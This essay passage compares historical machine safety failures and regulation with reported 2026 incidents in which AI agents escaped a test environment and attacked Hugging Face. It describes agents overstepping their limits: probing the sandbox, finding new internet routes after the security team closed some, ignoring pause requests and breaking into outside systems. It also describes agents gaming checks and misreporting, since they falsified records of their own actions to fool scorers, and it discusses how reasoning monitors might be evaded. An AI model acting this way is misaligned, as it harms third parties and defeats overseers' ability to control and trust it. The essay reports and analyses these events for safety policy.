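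OpenAI had a barrier and had tested it, but the agents themselves got through. In the factories, the machine stayed where it was and a worker climbed over the barrier or walked round it. Raising a factory's fence does not make the robot look for another gap, whereas OpenAI's security team closed some of the agents' routes in early July and the agents had found others by 8 July.

Instructions are a weaker kind of barrier, but they may help when a model is mistaken about where it is. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if it had told them clearly which systems were part of the test. A clearer rule might have made less difference to OpenAI's agents, many of which had already written that Hugging Face was outside their task.

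### Choosing an unplanned route

The die-casting robot had no routine for backing away when something blocked it. OpenAI says its agents similarly faced difficult tasks without a "safe exit", and it is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. The analogy works well up to this point, and the remedy is nearly the same. But the robot's arm kept pushing in the same direction until it stalled. When the agents were blocked, they looked for information about the scorer, then for ways into the places where they expected to find it. No machine in the early factory accidents did anything comparable.

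Hallevy's false account of Urada's death, in which the robot works out how to remove a threat to its mission, is closer to what these agents did than to what the robot did. The agents did not need malice to act this way. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report on the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

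Defenders of the analogy could point to OpenAI's control over training, which resembles a factory's control over a robot's program. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but the agents were still less predictable than the robot because training gave them a tendency to probe without specifying the steps. An engineer could read the robot's 27 steps in advance, whereas the plan to attack Hugging Face did not exist until the agents made it.

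Uber's car falls between the two. When the system detected an object partly in its lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path around the object. It could choose how to avoid the object, but only by steering and changing speed. It could not disable a traffic light or ask another car for help.

### Reach and cooperation

The agents could affect systems much further away than a robot or a car could, but they are not reported to have killed anyone. The robots and the car killed people because they were heavy, powerful machines moving close by. An agent on a network can injure people only through what its targets control or provide. A break-in at a company that stores data sets may lose money and expose private information, while the same behaviour in a hospital's systems could delay treatment. Mythos 5's break-in at the security company also shows that an agent can harm somebody it was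 not looking for, whereas workers near a robot at least had a chance to learn which part of the floor was dangerous.

One way copies of a system can make a failure worse is by separately repeating the same mistake, as in the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company. Uber's Volvos all ran the same software, so each would have had similar trouble with a person crossing outside a crosswalk. But the fault could kill only where someone was crossing and the operator was not watching, so any deaths would probably have come one at a time.

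OpenAI's agents also built on one another's work. An agent that found a way onto the internet could tell the others. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the information would help the rest. Counting only how many copies share a fault would miss this, because the group could do things that no single copy could. But agents also ignored requests to pause and got in the way of one another's work.

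The agents also made the investigation harder. NIOSH could measure the gaps in the rail because the robot had not hidden them. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples were small tests, and the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases.

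The agents did not hide their written reasoning, and it gave investigators much of their evidence. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences outside a model can contain it. But OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what had happened, and monitoring might work less well on unfamiliar misbehaviour or on a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

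### How much of the analogy survives

Nearly all of the analogy holds for a modern factory arm that still repeats stored steps. That includes the case for a fence with no gaps and a power switch that nobody can turn on by accident.

The lessons about management still apply to automated cars. Uber needed a working backup brake, a second operator, and supervisors who watched the videos. But cars can be kept apart from people only on a closed track, so on public roads the software has to recognise people and predict their movements. The early robot deaths provide no evidence about how well it does this.

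The same lessons about management apply to AI agents, as does the case for isolating them during tests. Cutting every outside connection would have kept both companies' agents away from other people's systems. That rule is much less practical for agents at work, because an agent that handles payments or messages needs a connection to do its job. Some US banks are therefore separating their agents from critical systems and limiting their access to other systems, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

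As well as inspecting a partial barrier of that kind, which would have been enough to find the gaps at the die-casting plant, people have to keep testing it against agents at least as capable as the ones it is meant to hold and watch for attempts to get through. The factory accidents don't show how long such a barrier would last, because the machines involved never looked for a way out.

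## Whether deaths bring safety rules in time

Companies put up many of the barriers described so far only after a machine had killed somebody. This suggests that societies learn from such deaths and write rules to prevent more, but how reassuring that is depends on how long the rules take and whether they address the danger that turns out to matter.

### Robot rules from 1982 to 2025

After Urada's death, Kawasaki fenced in its remaining robots at Akashi, but other factories had no duty to do the same. In December 1982, Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that Japan still had no rules for using robots safely, so each company relied on its own judgement. Large carmakers had taken fairly thorough precautions after years of trouble with early robots, but they had not published what they had learned, so other companies had to learn it for themselves.

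Japan's labour ministry amended its safety ordinance in June 1983, and most of the changes took effect on 1 July, almost two years after Urada died. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito summarise the new duties in *Labor Law*, a review of that year's legislation. Employers had to protect workers from collisions with a running robot, for example by putting up railings or fences. Before anyone inspected or repaired a robot within its reach, employers had to take steps such as stopping it, locking the operating switch and putting up a notice. Workers who taught a robot from close by needed written procedures and a way to stop it at once. Nakayama and colleagues thought the ministry had acted "belatedly", and they wanted it to require employers to interrupt normal operation during teaching as well.

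In Britain, the Machine Tool Trades Association and the Health and Safety Executive had drawn up their guide by June 1982, and The Press reported that the association would sell it for $16 a copy. The Executive's own guidance took longer. In December 1984, a minister told Parliament that officials were still preparing a document on safeguarding robots (Hansard, 1984).

The alert that NIOSH issued that same month came less than five months after the die-cast accident. Although the agency's investigators had named the victim's behaviour as the possible major factor, seven of the alert's twelve recommendations concerned the design of the workplace. The main ones were:

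- fit barriers with interlocked gates, and back them up with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that stop the robot when somebody crosses;
- keep people out of the gaps between a robot and any post that limits its arm;
- leave more clearance than a human worker would need for the same job;
- let technicians diagnose faults from outside the robot's reach, and if somebody has to go in, station a second person where he or she can switch the robot off;
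- train workers on the particular robot they will use, and repeat the training for experienced staff;
- allow nobody in until the robot is on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed.

The first two recommendations would probably have saved the die-cast operator, because he got in without opening the gate and the robot pinned him against a post. But NIOSH has no power to make rules, so it used the alert to ask managers, designers and trade journal editors to pass the advice on.

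The first American robot safety standard, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986), followed on 13 June 1986. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, approves standards that companies, unions and other interested parties have agreed on, and nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can make binding rules, but it then issued guidance. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) accepted a low railing only where the hazard was minimal and a proper guard was not feasible, which would have ruled out the railing at the die-casting plant. But the guidelines created no new duty, and inspectors "may use" the 1986 standard when they evaluated a factory.

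OSHA never made a rule specifically for robots. Its lockout-tagout rule, which covers machinery of all kinds, dates from September 1989, more than ten years after Williams was killed in a storage area where, according to Litton, the lockout was off.

The foreword to the 1999 edition of the standard, the Robotic Industries Association's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, still placed the "ultimate responsibility" for safeguarding people on those people themselves. The edition lists among its main changes a requirement to add safeguards to some existing installations. Owners of old robots had previously been freer to leave them unchanged.

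In 1992, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 10218, the first international standard for industrial robot safety. Its drafters worked from a Japanese industrial standard based on the 1983 rules, according to Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*. So the rules Japan adopted after its early accidents eventually influenced factories around the world. A 2006 revision allowed a suitably designed robot to share a workspace with a person if the factory assessed the risks. Japan relaxed its own rules to match in December 2013.

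That approach depends on people knowing about past accidents. But when Saito and colleagues surveyed 36 Japanese robot makers and 14 users in 2011, 44 percent of the makers and 36 percent of the users said they did not collect information on accidents. The sample was small, and fewer than half of those approached replied. Still, 30 years after Urada's death, many companies seem to have been assessing risks without studying how robots had hurt people.

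ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. It was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by A3, the industry association that helped write the standard. The American version followed in October. ANSI says that the main part of the American standard has grown from 162 pages to 374 since 2012, and that companies must now treat a cyberattack on a robot as a safety risk. It attributes the changes to new technology and does not mention a death, which suggests that the people who wrote robot standards no longer needed an accident to prompt them.

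### How much the deaths caused

The deaths clearly led to the fences at Akashi and the NIOSH alert. It is harder to establish how much they contributed to the wider rules, because work on robot safety had begun before most of the deaths.

Swedish researchers had surveyed robot accidents between 1976 and 1978. In 1981 West Germany sent ISO a proposal that defined a danger zone around the robot and suggested fences to contain anything it might throw. General Motors published robot safety standards in April 1984, three months before the die-cast accident. *Safeguarding Industrial Robots* (Lauck, 1984) reports that the company had also set up a system for reporting robot incidents, and that the greatest risk came when a jam or a failed part interrupted the normal cycle. Williams and Urada both died during such interruptions, but a company with thousands of machines could have learned of the risk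 from minor injuries.

Work on the American standard also began early. Sanderson and colleagues cite a proposed version from 1984, and committees seldom draft a standard within weeks of an accident. The die-cast operator's death may have sped up the work or changed some details, but the United States would very probably have had a robot standard by the late 1980s without it. The Japanese rules look more like a response to harm. Saito and colleagues write that the ministry made them after "a number of accidents", of which Urada's was the best known.

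The dates alone don't show that the operator's death led to the American standard, which appeared less than two years later. When accidents keep happening, any rule will follow one of them fairly closely. If deaths occurred at random about once every three years, which matches the two well-documented American cases between 1979 and 1984, a committee that ignored every death would still have a 47 percent chance of publishing its rule as soon after one as the real committee did. The choice of starting point also changes how fast the response looks, because the same standard appeared more than seven years after Williams's death.

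### Steam boilers

Steamboats are the usual example of safety rules coming slowly. In June 1816 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Washington* killed several people on the Ohio River. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 22 years later. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) reports an official estimate of about 230 steamboat explosions and more than 2,500 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

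Congress hesitated partly because many members doubted that the federal government had the power to interfere with private property in this way. Another obstacle was that engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. One popular theory blamed hydrogen that formed inside them. In 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began experiments, partly funded by the federal government, that disproved the hydrogen theory and traced explosions to causes such as excessive pressure, poor materials and low water. It published its conclusions in 1836, along with a draft law.

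Congress left most of the technical advice out of the Act of July 1838. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the Act did not define a safe boiler or set qualifications for engineers. It relied on punishment instead. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence in a civil suit unless the defendant could show otherwise, and a captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for manslaughter. Explosions on boats continued, killing more than 400 people in 1851 alone.

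The Act of August 1852 was much more specific. It set a maximum working pressure and required a yearly test with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Federal inspectors licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences. Deaths on passenger steamboats fell in the years that followed, but the law did not prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the Sultana's boilers near Memphis in April 1865. The boat was carrying several times the number of passengers it was built for, and well over 1,000 people died.

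The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. On 20 March 1905 an old spare boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, which collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 and soon adopted the first detailed state code for building and inspecting boilers.

Ohio adopted a boiler code in 1911, and other states were likely to follow. Boilermakers then had their own reason to want common rules, because each state could set different requirements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and issued a single code in 1915, which states gradually wrote into law. The shoe factory disaster led to the Massachusetts rules within two or three years. Similar rules took much longer to spread across the country, and they spread in good part because companies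 wanted to sell the same boiler everywhere.

### Factory fires and aircraft

New York moved faster after the fire at the Triangle Waist Company in March 1911, which killed 146 garment workers, some of them trapped behind a locked door. The state appointed a Factory Investigating Commission within about three months and had passed more than 30 laws on fire safety and working conditions by 1914. Garment workers had struck over pay, hours and conditions in 1909 and 1910, so unions and reformers already had demands and the organisation to press them. A factory fire in nearby Newark had killed about 25 women four months before the Triangle fire, but it had no comparable effect on New York's laws.

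Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane in September 1908, but Congress did not pass the Air Commerce Act until May 1926, nearly 18 years later. The loss of a navy airship in 1925 had set off a public quarrel over aviation policy. But aircraft makers had also been asking for federal licensing and inspection, because they thought people would not fly, and insurers would not cover those who did, as long as anyone could carry passengers in any aircraft.

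### Why some disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to explain such differences in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of what he and others call focusing events. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or points to greater harm in future, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time, which makes it harder for the people responsible to settle on an explanation before the news gets out. Calling these events "potential" lets researchers select them by these features first and then check which ones changed anything. If researchers instead identified focusing events by whether a law followed, no evidence could count against the theory.

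Birkland found that harm alone was seldom enough to change policy. Somebody has to use the event to argue for a policy, and it helps if that policy has already been proposed. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were well organised and Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Hurricanes did far more damage, but few groups lobbied for measures to limit future damage, so Congress mostly debated how to pay for relief.

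The robot deaths fit Birkland's description badly. Each killed one person in a private workplace. The Japanese authorities took five months to release the circumstances of Urada's death, and Williams's became national news only after a jury awarded damages for it. No group had formed around robot safety as such, but there was a small community of safety engineers, who have their influence through standards committees. That may be why the robot deaths led to technical standards and guidance, while the fire at the Triangle factory led to a commission and dozens of laws.

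### Deaths linked to chatbots

The first deaths to produce laws on AI chatbots were suicides, and the software's role in them is disputed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot that imitated a fictional character, and that the company had designed the service to encourage such attachments without adequately protecting children.

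In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a case, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. She also declined, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

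Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months, given him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. No court had yet tested either account at trial.

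The chatbot cases have left little on the public record compared with the robot deaths. A jury found Litton negligent before the company settled with Williams's family, and NIOSH published the measurements of the gaps in the rail. Garcia's case ended before any jury heard it. No agency is responsible for investigating deaths linked to chatbots the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so outsiders mostly know what the two sides chose to put in their filings.

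The number of users also makes the cause of a death hard to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and others may be alive because it directed them to help. A few deaths among so many people cannot show whether the chatbot does more harm than good overall, though the record of a conversation can show that it failed one person badly.

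Legislators did not wait for an answer. New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California's governor signed SB 243, a broader law on companion chatbots, in October. Under the California law, in force since January 2026, companies must:

- tell users that they are talking to software, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the procedure;
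- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 companies must report yearly to the state on their crisis referrals.

The law plainly addresses what Garcia and the Raines alleged, but some of its provisions might not have helped. Setzer reportedly knew that he was talking to software, so a reminder would have given him no new information. The requirement to have a crisis procedure is more relevant, though OpenAI says ChatGPT was already recommending help when Adam Raine died. The law mostly leaves companies to decide the harder question of what a chatbot should do when a user ignores that advice and carries on.

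The law's timing also shows why dates alone are poor evidence of cause. The governor signed it six months after Adam Raine died and seven weeks after his parents sued, but Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill that January, before Raine's death and soon after Garcia's lawsuit had made Setzer's death known. Garcia also campaigned for the bill. In Birkland's terms, Setzer's death became a focusing event when she made it public, and groups that had spent years pressing for limits on social media for children were ready to act on it.

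The companies changed some of their products before the law took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, more than a year after Garcia filed her lawsuit.

### Laws and promises about larger harms

A second set of AI rules deals with disasters that have not happened. California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as the chatbot law, covers the developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, must report critical safety incidents to the state, and must not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes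 effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

No AI accident on that scale had led to these laws, so they came early relative to the harm. They are also mild, since developers write their own safety plans and the state mainly requires them to publish and follow them. As worded, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the duty to report a loss of control applies when somebody has died or been injured, and the break-in caused no deaths or injuries.

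OpenAI itself responded quickly to the break-in. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in September after more trouble with its agents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The pauses slowed OpenAI's own work and addressed the source of the problem more directly than any of the laws did, but OpenAI controls when they start and end.

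On 29 September 2026, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

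Rules made before a disaster can also be delayed. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Officials argued that the technical standards were not ready. Still, no victim can argue for a law against a future accident the way a parent who had lost a child could argue for the chatbot bill in Sacramento.

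### Whether the AI rules are faster

For each rule, the table shows the delay from an early death or disaster and the delay from a later one close to the rule's adoption. Rules are dated by when they were adopted, though some took effect later.

| Rule | Early death or disaster | Delay | Later death or disaster | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboat law, 1838 | Washington, 1816 | 22 years | Pulaski, June 1838 | 3 weeks |
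| US aviation law, 1926 | Selfridge, 1908 | 17 years 8 months | Navy airship, 1925 | 8 months |
| Japanese robot rules, 1983 | Urada, 1981 | 1 year 11 months | | |
| US robot standard (voluntary), 1986 | Williams, 1979 | 7 years 4 months | Die-cast operator, 1984 | 1 year 10 months |
| California chatbot law, 2025 | Setzer, 2024 | 1 year 7 months | Raine, April 2025 | 6 months |

The chatbot law came far sooner after the early deaths than the steamboat law did, and somewhat sooner than Japan's robot rules. Unlike the American robot standard, it is also binding. In calendar time, governments have responded to the first deaths linked to AI chatbots about as quickly as they did to deaths from any machine on the list.

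How many people use a machine before a safety rule arrives matters more to the public than how long the rule takes. At the long-run growth rate of about 10 percent a year, the number of American robots would double in a little over seven years, roughly the delay between Williams's death and the standard. ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that October. At that pace, use would grow about fivefold in the 19 months the chatbot law took, so by this measure the law was slower than the robot standard.

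For the larger harms, what the rules require is a bigger problem than how soon they arrive. In some ways SB 53 resembles the steamboat law of 1838, which required inspections without defining a safe boiler. Congress could pass a stronger law in 1852 because engineers could by then specify a safe pressure and a test. Nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI system that might escape its developer's control. Boats exploded often enough in the fourteen years between the two laws to keep Congress's attention. If the first serious failure of an AI system is one that people cannot recover from, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, researchers will have to work out the equivalent of a safe pressure from tests and from incidents in which nobody dies.
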